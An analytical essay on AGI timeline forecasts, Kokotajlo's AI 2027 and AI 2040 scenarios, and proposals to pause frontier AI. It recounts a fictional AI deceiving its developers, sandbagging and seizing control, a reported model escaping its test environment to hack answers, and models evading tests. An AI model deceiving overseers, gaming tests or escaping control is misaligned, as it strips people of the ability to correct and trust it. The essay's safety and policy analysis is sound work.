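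The contributors say their numbers could easily have put the highest value on the earliest date if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. Their practical examples are more convincing because they depend mostly on how long the work takes. Teaching high school students about AI risk, or backing candidates for junior political office, makes much more sense if AGI comes in 2035 than in 2027. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most useful if it comes in 2027. These large differences fall within a range of dates that many forecasters consider reasonable, so they count against Brundage's claim. They also complicate Kokotajlo's early suggestion that people should give a little extra weight to AGI arriving soon, since a large donor might have reason to do the opposite.

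### Two cases from November 2026

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) told many people working on AI safety to change jobs or projects, after METR reported in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. His median estimate for the arrival of superintelligence was perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He argued that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Most non-technical people in the field were working on plans that could not produce results by then.

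He wanted them to do one of three things instead: press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, lobby California for a law or executive order, or prepare to lobby the federal government. The last would make sense only after an incident about ten times as severe as an earlier one involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. For technical people outside the companies, he recommended measuring AI progress, research automation and computing use, so that others could check whether a company had paused. He still wanted some researchers to work on alignment, especially that of the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence comes soon.

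This is the kind of example Brundage asked for, because few people with a median of 2045 would give such advice. But the advice depends on more than the date, because a campaign with a one-year deadline is useful only if it has some chance of succeeding within a year. Moses (2026) looked into this in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* after reading Jurkovic's estimate that only the equivalent of 15 full-time people were working on AI safety legislation in the state. California laws ordinarily take effect the following January. Anything faster needs a place in the budget, an executive order, emergency powers, or an urgency clause passed by a two-thirds vote. Moses concluded that passing new bills in time would be much harder, though possible.

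An executive order can be faster. On September 18, California's governor gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend policies on outside verification and emergency shutdown, among other things. But these were only recommendations, far from a pause. If a pause within a year is very unlikely, a slower plan could be the better choice even for someone who shares Jurkovic's forecast.

The other case is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. They disagree most about whether improvement in AI software can drive further improvement. In such a loop, better AIs would use a fixed supply of computing more effectively to produce still better AIs, and this would continue through many orders of magnitude. Erdil doubts the evidence supports much confidence in this loop. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel,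 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

The two men agreed that the difference was not huge, and that on either number the world needs a sensible plan and does not have one. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty will be necessary. They had been much further apart in an earlier dialogue, *AI Timelines*, from when Kokotajlo was at OpenAI. There his median for AI that could do 99% of fully remote jobs was four years away, and Erdil's was forty. Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040.

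People with these probabilities can agree on so much because a project is often better under both. Suppose a fast project does good only if such AI arrives before 2029, and a slow project does good only if it does not. At 50%, the fast project is better if it would do more good in the early case than the slow one would in the late case. At 20%, it has to do more than four times as much good. So the two forecasts lead to different choices only when the fast project would do between one and four times as much good as the slow one. There is hardly any plan yet for handling superintelligence, so making one could easily do more than four times as much good, and both forecasters would want it.

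Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI research, while Kokotajlo's group wants a pause as soon as possible, as Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree partly because of their timelines and partly because of their views on how well future AIs will treat people. A pause requires large sacrifices and is hard to repeat, so when to call for one depends on how close the danger is. The leader of PauseAI US presented a pause as a plan that works on almost any timeline, but Erdil's objection suggests that the plan depends more on the date than that.

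The conversation also partly supports Wentworth. The disagreement over 2029 comes largely from a disagreement about one mechanism, the feedback loop in AI research. Evidence about that mechanism would be more useful than another survey of dates, and it would also change the estimated date.

### Forecasts that move faster than projects

Even if the date matters, a forecast may be too unstable to use. The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for automated coding by several years in December 2025, moved it earlier again in April, and tentatively planned to publish revisions every quarter. A doctorate takes years, and a student cannot start over each time the forecast changes.

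Most revisions to an AGI timeline don't change the best choice. In the earlier example of the one-year Project A and the six-year Project B, the choice changes only if a revision moves the median from one side of about three years to the other.

A new forecast is less likely to justify switching projects once someone has made progress on the current one. Suppose someone is halfway through Project B and considers abandoning it for A. B now needs three more years, only two more than A, and is still worth three times as much. The two are then equally good choices if a window that is open after one year has a one-in-three chance of staying open for two more. For a window with the same chance of closing each year, that means an annual chance of about 42% and a median closing date only 15 months away. A new forecast that would keep someone from starting a long project may therefore be no reason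 to abandon one already under way. Forecasts should have the most influence on people who are choosing what to do next.

Some people suspect that the revisions have little to do with evidence. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, compared talk of AI doom to a sound that seems to rise forever but is repeating itself. He predicted that in 2028 people would say AGI was taking a little longer than they had thought but was just around the corner. He proposed that if the situation then feels much as it did in 2025, they should seriously reconsider their focus on doom.

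Since then, forecasters have more often underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months is a short test, and steady progress on current tasks does not prove that AI research will soon be automated. But errors that mostly go in one direction are a reason to correct a forecast, and these errors don't support the idea that forecasters keep promising progress that never comes.

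A more serious problem is that many people now revise their forecasts together. Within two weeks of the release of METR's November report, Mowshowitz collected reactions to it from several prominent commentators. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted Kokotajlo's conversation with Erdil, now expected superintelligence by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic's advice to change jobs relied on the same report, including conclusions about Anthropic that outsiders cannot fully check. If those conclusions are wrong, many people could abandon useful long-term work at the same time and for the same reason.

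Tsvi complained in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that people trying to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes within ten years. A field with thousands of people can prepare for several dates, even though each person has to choose a single job. The more people already preparing for early dates, the stronger the case for the next person to prepare for a later one, even if that person thinks an early AGI is more likely.

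## His written scenarios, how they fared, and what they recommend

Kokotajlo writes scenarios, which are detailed, dated stories of how AI development could go, to work out what happens on the way to AGI. A forecast of when AGI will arrive leaves this out, and people who want their work to be ready in time need to know both. His first two long scenarios were predictions, and the third is a plan.

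### A story written forward

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) came out more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible history of 2022 he could, then assumed it had all happened when writing 2023, and continued this way through the end of 2026.

He thought that serious discussion of AI's future relied too much on phrases like "multipolar takeoff", which two people can use while picturing quite different events. Writing the events down exposes the difference. It can also change the writer's mind by showing that an outlandish possibility needs only ordinary steps, or that a sensible-sounding one has a gap nobody can fill. Most storytellers choose an ending and arrange events to reach it, but someone working forward has to keep asking what would really happen next.

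The drawback is that a detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. Suppose a story has ten turning points, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from his story quickly, and he challenged future critics to produce an equally detailed story from 2021 that had done better.

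In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with him for the magazine Asterisk and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate." He had foreseen popular chatbots, a surge of hype in 2023 and training runs costing more than $100 million. He also predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger than about letting them work longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating models. This is close to today's reasoning models and agents. He correctly predicted a fight between the United States and China over chips, though it began in 2022, not 2024 as he expected.

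One of his successful predictions was about alignment research. In his scenario for 2025, researchers set traps in which an AI seems able to gain by treachery, and the results are so confusing that people can use them to support almost any conclusion. Collier thought much the same had happened in reality.

His worst prediction was about propaganda. He expected political campaigns, governments and technology companies to use AI to shift opinion so effectively that the internet would split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, China and Russia. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though covert influence is hard to measure. He also expected new factories to relieve the chip shortage in 2024, but most fell behind schedule. He thought agents would come from training language models to play games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation,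 but companies instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.

Asked how far this record should make people trust his later work, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 story but more technological change, including new AI designs and the automation of AI research. Kokotajlo predicted what AI would be able to do well, mostly by asking what the obvious next step was. He was worse at predicting how institutions would use it and how fast industry could build, and the endings of *AI 2027* depend heavily on institutions and factories. The 2021 story is also a small sample, and people revisit it partly because it did well.

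The record doesn't yet cover the most important part of the story, the 2027 chapter, which Kokotajlo never finished or published. He explained in a later note that AI takes over in that chapter. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was decades away had found the published chapters reasonable without noticing that they were leading to a takeover.

### AI 2027 and its two endings

For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues again wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises simulating the development of AGI and on comments from more than 100 people.

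The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its agents are unreliable in 2025, but by April 2027 it has a superhuman coder, and China has stolen a copy. Later models do most of OpenBrain's research and make progress ten times as fast. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, and runs 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed. Tests of the model's internal activity suggest it is deceiving the company and holding back its best work. The news leaks to the press, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue.

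In Kokotajlo and colleagues' "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The alignment researchers have found evidence of deception, but they can't stop Agent-4 from designing a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. The AIs eventually kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts the memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and outside researchers join the alignment team. They confirm that the model is misaligned, and the company shuts it down. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the company then switches to designs that keep the model's reasoning readable. This produces a superintelligence that is aligned but answers to a small group of company leaders and officials.

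AI 2027 aims for accuracy and says it is "not a recommendation," but readers can still use it to guide action by working backward from the committee's decision. The committee has only weeks, so the slowdown is possible only if researchers already have tests that can detect the deception and evidence strong enough to persuade executives who would rather continue. The company also needs a way to bring in outsiders quickly and a training method that keeps reasoning readable without giving up too much performance. Work on any of these can start now and would be useful whenever a company discovers that its best model is deceiving it, even if the rest of the story is wrong.

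The story is a better guide to which decisions will come up than to how people will make them. The AI Futures Project starts its tabletop exercises at April 2027 in the story because, according to its *About Us* page, that is the last point that feels close to a robust prediction. After that, governments may take extreme measures, and the exercises end in very different ways.

### An objection, and a grade

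One reader of the scenario argued against the slowdown ending, saying that an AI as capable as Agent-4 would not let the committee restrict its memory, since it could get its way through persuasion and office politics. One of the scenario's co-authors called this a good objection and gave three replies. Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but much weaker at politics. The committee might act before Agent-4 learned of the decision. And if Agent-4 could manipulate the committee, events would go roughly as in the race ending, so the objection may only show that the slowdown ending is unlikely.

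The last reply is a major concession because, if the committee's decision comes too late, the point of no return is earlier than the vote, and researchers need their evidence before anyone trains Agent-4. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) later explored a version in which the company doesn't shut down its misaligned model and has two rivals only a month behind.

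Other critics thought the dates were too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised that to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. But the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they average, since averaging individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75% in February.

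In the story, AI advances from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid 2029. By the same arithmetic, 75% of the pace gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. They expected somewhat later dates in practice because growth in computing and staff would probably slow.

In November, however, Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was already speeding up research as much as the story had predicted it would five months later. This doesn't contradict the earlier grade, which averaged many measures from 2025. The newer figure is a single, uncertain measure, but the timing of the story's 2027 events depends more on how much AI speeds up research than on any benchmark score.

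In July, Kokotajlo also said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment was going somewhat worse than he had expected and governance somewhat better. An OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to its test, which was more blatant than anything that happens in 2026 in *AI 2027*. But the Trump administration had been more willing to confront AI companies than the government in the story.

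### A plan with its own deadlines

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, in July 2026. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* contrasts this with several other plans, including Plan D, in which companies race as fast as they can; Plan C, in which the leader uses its lead of a few months to work on safety; and Plan S, in which governments halt frontier development indefinitely.

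Kokotajlo thinks that writing out a plan as a scenario tests it. On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast, he called this method "scenario scrutiny" and argued that many ambitious plans turn out to be unworkable once someone works through how to carry them out.

Plan A first requires the two governments to find nearly all advanced AI chips and move them to data centers that both can inspect. Companies publish their research, and both countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause when AIs are about as good as the best human experts. Those AIs then work on alignment, under close monitoring, for as long as it takes to solve.

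Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan doesn't go as slowly as possible. Arms control agreements tend to collapse after a few decades at most. The authors estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them could reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat over a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a dangerous project might eventually need only a small, easily hidden computer.

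Tom Davidson criticized the plan for creating "dry tinder." Companies would keep building data centers while governments held back AI research, so if the agreement failed, the race would resume with far more computing power. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, estimates in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* that ten times less computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the relationship works the same way in reverse, ten times more would make it about six times faster.

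The plan would make new data centers easy to destroy. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's data centers, or both could build in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. Kokotajlo thinks a failed agreement would then leave the world no worse off than before. That depends on governments destroying extremely valuable property during a crisis. Larsen suggests working out a version that limits computing power from the start.

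Kokotajlo's group put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. He thinks that even if it does, there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but that every alternative he knows of is worse.

### From a 2027 date to a pause

In the story the international agreement comes first, but by late July Kokotajlo favored American regulation first, followed by an invitation to China. Five of his colleagues developed this idea in August in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. He gave feedback but was not an author. They proposed four options:

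- a temporary pause, with companies using all their computing to serve customers
- a requirement to spend, for example, 70% of computing on customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research
- a limit on each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors with full access

For the last option, they gave an example of about 1% existential risk per company per month. Three companies at that level for a year and a half would carry a total risk of about 42%. The authors admit this is enormous, but in the same example they put the risk of AI takeover without any slowdown at 75%.

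They agreed that strict limits should begin by about the time of the Automated Coder, but disagreed on whether to impose them right away. They attributed this disagreement partly to their different forecasts for when that milestone will arrive, so their timelines affected their advice even though they share an organization and a set of proposals.

On September 30, Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* makes two immediate recommendations. The first is much greater transparency, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents involving rogue AIs, with six days on its premises. The second is to shift computing away from AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic were each estimated to use about half their computing for it, and he suggested reducing that to a level such as 10%.

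He also warned that misalignment was getting harder to detect because models increasingly recognized when people were testing them, were becoming expert hackers, and were producing less informative written reasoning. If he is right, the period in which alignment researchers can learn most from reading that reasoning may end before the first automated researchers arrive.

In November, Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who now forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher for 2027, called on companies to pause or greatly slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

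They start from the claim that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher by then. A misaligned one would help design its successors and could pass on its goals. Researchers could try to solve alignment sooner, but Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year. Some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, and developers may have to stop and restart training several times. He thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the work. Choosing different research projects cannot close a gap that large, so the remaining option is to delay the AI.

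A company that paused alone would probably lose its lead, so the pause has to cover the industry. The August paper estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, so a longer delay needs an international agreement. It also suggested that slowing American companies would slow China, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms.

The argument depends as much on how hard alignment is as on when AGI arrives. Someone who thinks current methods will make the first automated researchers trustworthy can accept the 2027 forecast and see no need for a pause. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's pessimism but expects AGI in 2045 can reasonably use the time to prepare for a pause instead.

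There is also a case for waiting even if AGI is close. The August authors thought extra time would be most valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risk is higher and capable AIs can help with safety research. An early pause uses up some of America's lead when time is less valuable. But a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the threshold after it has done so. These risks seem a good reason to start early, particularly if progress is about to speed up, though that is a judgment about politics, where Kokotajlo's forecasting record is weaker.

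### What is left for alignment researchers

Only companies and governments can carry out most of this advice. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people who understand hardware should build devices for verifying an agreement, and that people in policy should work for limits on AI research, better tracking of chips and protection for whistleblowers. Larsen's list of further research is mostly about verification, government and economics.

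Some of the proposals would require a lot of work from alignment researchers. If companies had to spend a quarter of their computing on published safety research, researchers would need enough experiments worth running at that scale. The August proposal would start with about 5%, to learn whether the work improves safety without making models much more capable. Outside assessors can't enforce a 1% monthly limit on risk unless researchers find a credible way to estimate it.

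The most direct advice for alignment researchers is in a supplement to *AI 2040* that covers Plan C, in which a responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company should normally keep advancing its AIs until they could take over safety research if they were aligned, then pause and spend most of its lead making them trustworthy enough for that work. Researchers would study deliberately misaligned models to learn how to prevent scheming, and build tests of whether an AI does honest, competent work on problems that people find hard to check. Even so, an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result of this plan.

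The roadmap ties its phases to what AI can do, so a company could follow it without settling on a date. The preparation phase ends when AI makes research labor about three times as fast. If Cotra's November estimate of roughly ten times is right for Anthropic, it has already passed this point. Researchers still need a forecast to decide what to work on, because they must judge whether they can build and check those tests before the company's lead runs out.
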